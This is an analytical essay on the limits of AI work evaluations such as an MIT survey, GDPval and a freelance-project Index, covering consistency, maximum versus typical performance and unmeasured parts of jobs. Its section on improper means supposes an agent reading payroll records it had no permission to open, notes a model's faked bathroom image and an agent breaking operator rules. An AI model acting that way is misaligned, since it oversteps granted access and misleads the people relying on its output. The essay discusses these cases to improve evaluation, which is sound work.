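Each model in the MIT survey answered each assignment once. An acceptance rate of 60% could mean that the model always succeeds on 60% of tasks and never on the rest, or that it succeeds 60% of the time on every task. One attempt per task can't distinguish these cases, but they would mean very different things to someone who relies on the model every month:

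| How the model performs | Acceptance rate, one attempt | Tasks with five acceptable attempts out of five | Tasks with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks, never on the others | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks, 30% on the other half | 60% | 30% | 92% |
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every task | 60% | 8% | 99% |

The second-to-last column is the relevant one for a company that wants to automate its monthly expense report. A designer who asks for five drafts and picks the best can use the last column, if the designer can recognize a good draft. One setup in *GDPval* works this way, with GPT-5 producing four versions and a GPT-5 judge choosing one.

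Measuring consistency requires repeated attempts at the same task. *GDPval*'s data could show how often all three of a model's attempts at a task succeeded. Raters' errors would make models look less consistent than they are, because two equally good attempts can get different verdicts. Having the same experts judge all the attempts at a task would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Companies may also need a higher success rate than the headline figure. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models in the MIT survey reached 80% only on tasks of about five minutes or less. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so limiting AI to shorter tasks is an inefficient way to make it dependable.

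### Typical and maximum performance

Psychologists distinguish what people can do when they try their hardest from what they do on an ordinary day. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' results on a short timed test with records of their normal shifts and found only a weak relationship. A test measures maximum performance if people know someone is assessing them, try as hard as they can, and only have to keep it up for a short time.

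An AI system doesn't get bored, but its performance depends on how much computing its users pay for and how they set it up. The recent Index scores reflect close to the models' maximum performance, because the July tests used a high reasoning setting and a spending limit of $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. In 2025, generating a deliverable cost $2.34 on average. The MIT survey used default settings and a single answer, which is closer to what a casual user gets, although casual users seldom write such complete requests.

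A company can buy an AI system's best performance for every task, but an employee can't work at full effort all year, so the difference between typical and maximum performance is partly a matter of price for AI. That price can be high, since half of the Index's projects cost $200 or less when a freelancer did them, not far above the $150 limit, and someone still has to check the AI's work.

An employer who wants to know how an AI typically performs should look at a random sample of its everyday work. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* comes closer to this than most benchmarks because it uses records of real customers' requests. Its researchers first had to remove 16.1% of the traffic, which came from an internal test account and from people clicking on suggested questions. Some of those clicks returned stored reports, which almost never failed, so leaving them in would have made the agent look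 more reliable.

### Ability that acceptance rates miss

An acceptance rate can also understate what a model can do. The MIT survey's word limit, single prompt and lack of tools may all have held the models back. In *GDPval*, models did better when they spent more effort on reasoning. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check the appearance of its files, the share of attempts in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%. GPT-5 had been able to do this all along, but an evaluation with only the original instructions would not have shown it.

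The survey's conditions may also hide progress. From October 2025 to November 2026, the best score on the Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, multiplying the odds of success by about 27. In the MIT survey, models released a year later had about 1.5 times the odds of success. The two trends cover different periods, and the Index's agents also got more time and better software. But much of the recent progress is in using programs, working for many hours and correcting mistakes, and a model that writes a single page of text can show little of this.

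The scale also can't distinguish between degrees of quality above an average worker's. Any answer better than an average worker's gets a 9, whether it is slightly better or would impress the best lawyer in the country. If a future model gets a 9 on nearly everything, the survey won't show whether its successor is better. Evaluators could add higher categories, such as "as good as the best work I have seen," or have raters compare the two models' answers directly.

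Direct comparisons also help rank agents when nearly all their work is unacceptable. In 2025, Manus completed six projects on the Index and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two, too few for a reliable ranking. The Index's researchers had raters compare pairs of agents' deliverables and converted the results into Elo ratings. The 98-point difference between these two agents implies that raters would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time, counting each tie as half a preference.

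### Parts of the job that nobody rated

Psychologists call it criterion deficiency when a measure of performance leaves out parts of the job that matter. A supermarket that judges its cashiers only by speed ignores whether they are polite to customers. Measuring speed more carefully won't solve the problem, because even a perfect measure of speed leaves out politeness.

AI evaluations have a similar gap. The Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and excludes projects that require contact with the client or a team, such as tutoring and project management. *GDPval* leaves out communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge and the use of proprietary software. The MIT survey leaves out tasks that depend on repeated exchanges with other people. All three omit much the same kinds of work, so good results on all of them would be little evidence that AI can do that work.

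Suppose an evaluation covers tasks that take up 60% of a paralegal's time, and AI does 90% of this work acceptably. AI can then handle between 54% and 94% of the job, depending on how much of the other 40% it can do. More ratings of the same tasks won't narrow this range.

Even within a task, a request for a deliverable can leave out valuable parts of the work. A good paralegal who summarizes a case may notice that a filing deadline is approaching and warn the lawyer. A rater who sees only the summary has no reason to mark it down for omitting the warning. Evaluators could test for this by including a problem that the request doesn't mention, such as a date in one of the files that makes the plan impossible, and recording whether the AI points it out.

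### Good results by improper means

Psychologists also treat harmful conduct, such as theft, lying or ignoring safety rules, as a separate part of job performance. An employee can produce excellent work and still do the employer a lot of harm. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by looking for shared interests and the other by making threats. Someone who looks only at the discount would rate them equally.

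The same problem occurs in simpler machines. Cherep and colleagues describe research on a controller that only switched a simulated robot's motors fully on or off. It did as well as more sophisticated controllers on standard tests, but the scores didn't account for wear on the machine, and such abrupt movements can damage a real robot.

This matters a lot for agents that can open files, send messages and run programs, but little for the MIT survey, where the models only write text. Suppose an agent gets the right figure for a budget memo by reading payroll records that it has no permission to open. The memo would be identical to one from an agent that asked the payroll department. In the Index, GPT-5.5's fake picture of a bathroom was detectable from the accompanying 3D model, but to detect the payroll breach, an evaluator would need a record of what the agent did.

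Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*, use such records to score an agent's report and its working process separately. On 62 tasks, two of the agents had almost the same process score (81.90 and 81.87 out of 100) but different report scores (78.41 and 76.00), so one score can't substitute for the other. But the process score mainly covers planning, tool use, recovery from failures and efficiency. An agent that broke a rule quickly and competently might still do well on it, so conduct needs a separate check.

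*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* turns a business agent's instructions into rules and checks whether the agent followed them. The researchers found 134 answers that named the company operating the agent when the user hadn't asked, which they read the instructions as forbidding. They report conduct separately instead of combining it with the other results in a weighted total. A new version of the agent must also pass a check that allows no violations of the most important rules before it goes into wider use. This is a sensible way to treat serious misconduct, because a weighted total would let an agent make up for a breach of confidentiality by writing better reports.

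Process checks can wrongly penalize an agent for solving a problem in an unusual but legitimate way. A client who gets a good spreadsheet, for example, may not care in which order the agent filled in the cells. Evaluators can avoid such penalties by deciding in advance which actions are unacceptable whatever the result, such as deception, threats and unauthorized access.

### Why employers' verdicts still matter

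Despite these problems, employers act on whether they find work acceptable. A manager decides whether to send a memo after reading it for a few minutes, and usually doesn't commission an expert audit. Ratings from people who know the job and judge the work as a manager would may therefore predict which tasks companies will hand over to AI better than ratings from experts who spend days looking for mistakes. Mertens and colleagues similarly defend judging only the final output because many people assess work that way in practice.

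Some evidence suggests that visible success affects what people do next. When a conversation with the business agent in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* ended in failure, users repeated the request in their next conversation 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.4% after a success. But these failures were hard to miss because the agent hadn't delivered an answer, and users can't react in the same way to a wrong figure that looks plausible.

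Defenders of acceptance rates can also point out that people make mistakes their managers don't notice. Requiring AI work to pass a thorough audit would be unfair if nobody applies the same test to human work. The MIT survey has no human answers, so it can't show whether 60% is far below what workers achieve or close to it. Mixing answers from experienced workers into the survey, under the same word limit and without labels, would provide that comparison. Experts could then check the accepted answers from both groups for hidden errors.

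An acceptance rate is a better guide to whether a company will try AI for a task than to whether it will keep using it. A client who finds invented references in a report may check the next one line by line or stop using AI. Companies must also consider the price, regulations and the cost of connecting the AI to their systems, so Mertens and colleagues distinguish what AI can do from how widely employers will adopt it.

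Brand and Burnham expect that high benchmark scores would lead workers to delegate more tasks to AI and spend more of their time checking the results, rather than AI taking over whole jobs. If so, checking time becomes as important as whether someone accepts the work. An evaluator could measure both in a real workplace by recording how long people spend checking each AI deliverable, then counting the corrections, complaints and repeated work over the six months after a deliverable is accepted. Doing the same for deliverables made by people would show how many of these problems are specific to AI.
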